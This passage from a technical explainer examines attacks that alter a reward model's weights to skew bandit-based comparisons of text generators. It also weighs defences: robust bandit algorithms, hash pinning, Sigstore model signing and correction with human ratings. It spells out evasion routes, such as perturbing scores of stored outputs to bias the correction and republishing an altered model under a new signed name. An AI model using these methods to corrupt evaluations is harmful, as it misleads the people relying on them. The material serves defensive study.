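| Algorithm | Arms | Pulls | Features | Settings | Length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Slow | 3 and 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | "Corruption parameter" 0.5 | About 0.3 |
| UCB with trimmed mean | 3 and 5 | 100 and 1,000 | 1,000 | ε = 0.15, α = 0.1 | About 0.2 |

These results don't contradict either guarantee, because both assume limited corruption, whereas changing the weights can alter every reward. With independent features of variance 1, a perturbation of length 0.3 shifts a typical output's score up or down by about 0.24 points. Over 1,000 pulls, the corruption adds up to roughly 240. A slow copy tuned to this value would make about four pulls in the whole run, too few to compare three arms. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1, as the guarantee requires, would shrink both the corruption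 and the gaps between arms.

Trimming is similarly limited because it removes a few extreme scores but doesn't correct a moderate shift in all of them. It also doesn't work for an arm that has been pulled only once, because there is nothing to trim.

The settings were also outside the range of the theory. For the trimmed mean, ε was larger than α, and α was about ten times the value permitted for a one-point gap. For Fast-Slow, the setting of 0.5 cannot be C, because the slow copy would then have to run with probability 2. If 0.5 is instead the probability of running the slow copy, the algorithm was configured for a total corruption of only 2.

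At 1,000 pulls, the guarantees would be too loose to be useful even without an attack on the weights. For three arms with gaps of 0.5, C = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the Fast-Slow bound is about 1,450 if the unknown constant is set to 1, while the largest possible regret is 500. The trimmed-mean bound also exceeds the largest possible regret, even with a gap of 1. The tests show that two robust algorithms don't stop the attack at this scale, but their guarantees didn't imply that they would.

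Fast-Slow chooses at random which copy makes each pull, so an attacker who has to set the weights in advance can't know those choices. Hosseini and colleagues don't explain how their attack handled this. If the attack used the actual random choices, the 100% figure overstates what such an attacker could achieve.

Theorem 3.4, which concerns the size of the perturbation, also does not cover the runs with 1,000 pulls. It requires at least KT features, which is 3,000 for three arms and 5,000 for five, but the experiments had 1,000. The condition is therefore sufficient for a small successful attack but apparently not necessary, although the theorem concerns ordinary UCB and a full planned sequence of pulls.

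### Checking the file

Robust algorithms and shuffling are meant to limit the damage from an altered reward model. Comparing the model's hash with the original's reveals any change, however small, whereas model merging only weakens a perturbation.

An evaluator can pin a model by recording its exact version and hash and refusing any other file. Pinning would have protected users against the replaced models in Saraf and Balassiano's demonstration. However, Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a pinned hash only shows that the file hasn't changed since someone pinned it, and the file may have been the wrong one from the start.

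A pinned hash can prove that nobody fitted the reward model's weights to the logged outputs, if the evaluator records the hash before generating those outputs and it still matches when the bandit runs. This holds even if the model's publisher is dishonest, unless the publisher could predict the outputs from public prompts and seeds. But a dishonest publisher could still have trained the model to favor a trigger, which doesn't require access to the outputs.

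Signatures help someone who downloads a model for the first time and has no earlier hash to compare against. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the publisher's software makes a manifest, a list of every file in the model's folder with its hash. The publisher then signs the manifest, and the evaluator checks the signature and recalculates the hashes. This would also reveal changes to code stored alongside the weights, but not to code that the evaluator gets from elsewhere.

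Sigstore is a free signing service that means publishers don't have to guard a secret key for years. The publisher logs in, receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes, and signs within that time. The signature and certificate go into a public log. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name.

Standards for signing models are recent. In April 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a model-signing library it developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). In June, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, announced a common specification, OpenSSF Model Signing, with contributors from companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM (OpenSSF, 2025). The specification works for any model format and size, and publishers can sign with Sigstore or their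 own keys.

Large companies have been the first to adopt the standard. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting the standard too. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* was still labelled "Alpha" when it was released in October 2025, so the software is less settled than Google implied by calling it "stable".

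A valid signature shows who signed a file, or at least whose account did, but not that the file can be trusted. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) gives an example from ordinary software. When attackers compromised the Ultralytics project in December 2024, their first malicious releases came from the project's own release process and carried valid attestations, which are signed statements of a file's origin. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen access token, had none. An evaluator who required attestations would have rejected only the later batch.

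Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on December 3, 2026, describes a flaw in the signing system Sigstore that let an attacker with one stolen login token forge signatures indefinitely. Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed signature was valid for every message. A second weakness, in how Sigstore handled timestamps, let a ten-minute certificate be used after it expired. The maintainers fixed the flaw on November 22, the day Chainguard reported it.

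The simplest way for an attacker to get around signing is to publish the altered reward model under a new name, with a valid signature, and present it as an improved version. A signature therefore helps only evaluators who know whose signature to expect.

### Correcting scores with trusted ratings

When a reward model may have been manipulated, a few human ratings can correct its scores. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a bandit algorithm for a similar problem. It combines true rewards, which are hard to obtain, with easily obtained model scores, called surrogate rewards, that may be badly biased.

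In a comparison of generators, each pull would return a human rating and the reward model's score for the same output. The evaluator also has many stored outputs with only the reward model's score. For each arm, the estimated quality is

average rating − λ · (average score of rated outputs − average score of stored outputs)

The term in brackets shows whether the rated outputs happened to be better or worse than usual for that arm. The factor λ determines how much to correct for this:

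λ = N/(n + N) × (covariance of ratings and scores) / (variance of scores)

where n is the number of rated outputs and N the number of stored ones.

Suppose people rate ten outputs from one generator at 6.0 on average. The reward model gives those ten an average of 7.5, and it gives 90 stored outputs an average of 7.1. If ratings rise by 0.8 points for each extra point of score, λ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rated outputs were apparently a little better than usual, so the estimate is

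6.0 − 0.72 × (7.5 − 7.1) ≈ 5.7

If an attacker changed the weights so that every output from this generator scored two points higher, both averages in the brackets would rise by two and the estimate would stay the same. The reward model can score the wrong generator highest and still be useful, as long as it scores better outputs above worse ones within each arm.

The saving depends on the correlation between ratings and scores, ρ. Compared with using the ratings alone, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of about

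1 − ρ² · N/(n + N)

With ρ = 0.8 and the numbers above, this is 0.42, so ten ratings are worth about 24. If the scores are unrelated to the ratings, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the ratings. Ji and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed rewards and scores, their algorithm's long-run regret is never higher than the best achievable without surrogate rewards. The algorithm also had lower regret than ordinary UCB in tests on choosing language models and recommending videos, but none of these tests involved an attacker.

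The method assumes that the scores of stored and newly rated outputs come from the same distribution, and a perturbation fitted to the log would violate this. If the attacker raises the scores of the 90 stored outputs by one point each, and people honestly rate ten newly generated outputs whose scores hardly change, the estimate rises by 0.72 points. With 1,000 independent features, raising the stored scores this much requires a perturbation of length only about 0.3.

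New outputs are therefore a weakness here if the evaluator combines them with scores from the old log, although they are a good defence elsewhere. It would be safer for the evaluator to download the reward model first and then choose outputs at random from the log for people to rate. The perturbation would then shift the scores of rated and unrated outputs equally on average, and the correction would cancel the shift. If people always rated the first ten outputs of each arm, the attacker could leave the scores of those outputs unchanged and raise the rest.

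The human ratings also have to be trustworthy, because an attacker who can bribe raters or pose as one doesn't need to alter the reward model. A second reward model could replace the human raters, but the estimates would then approach that model's average scores, including any bias in them. This still gives some protection if the second model comes from a different publisher, because the attacker would have to alter both models.
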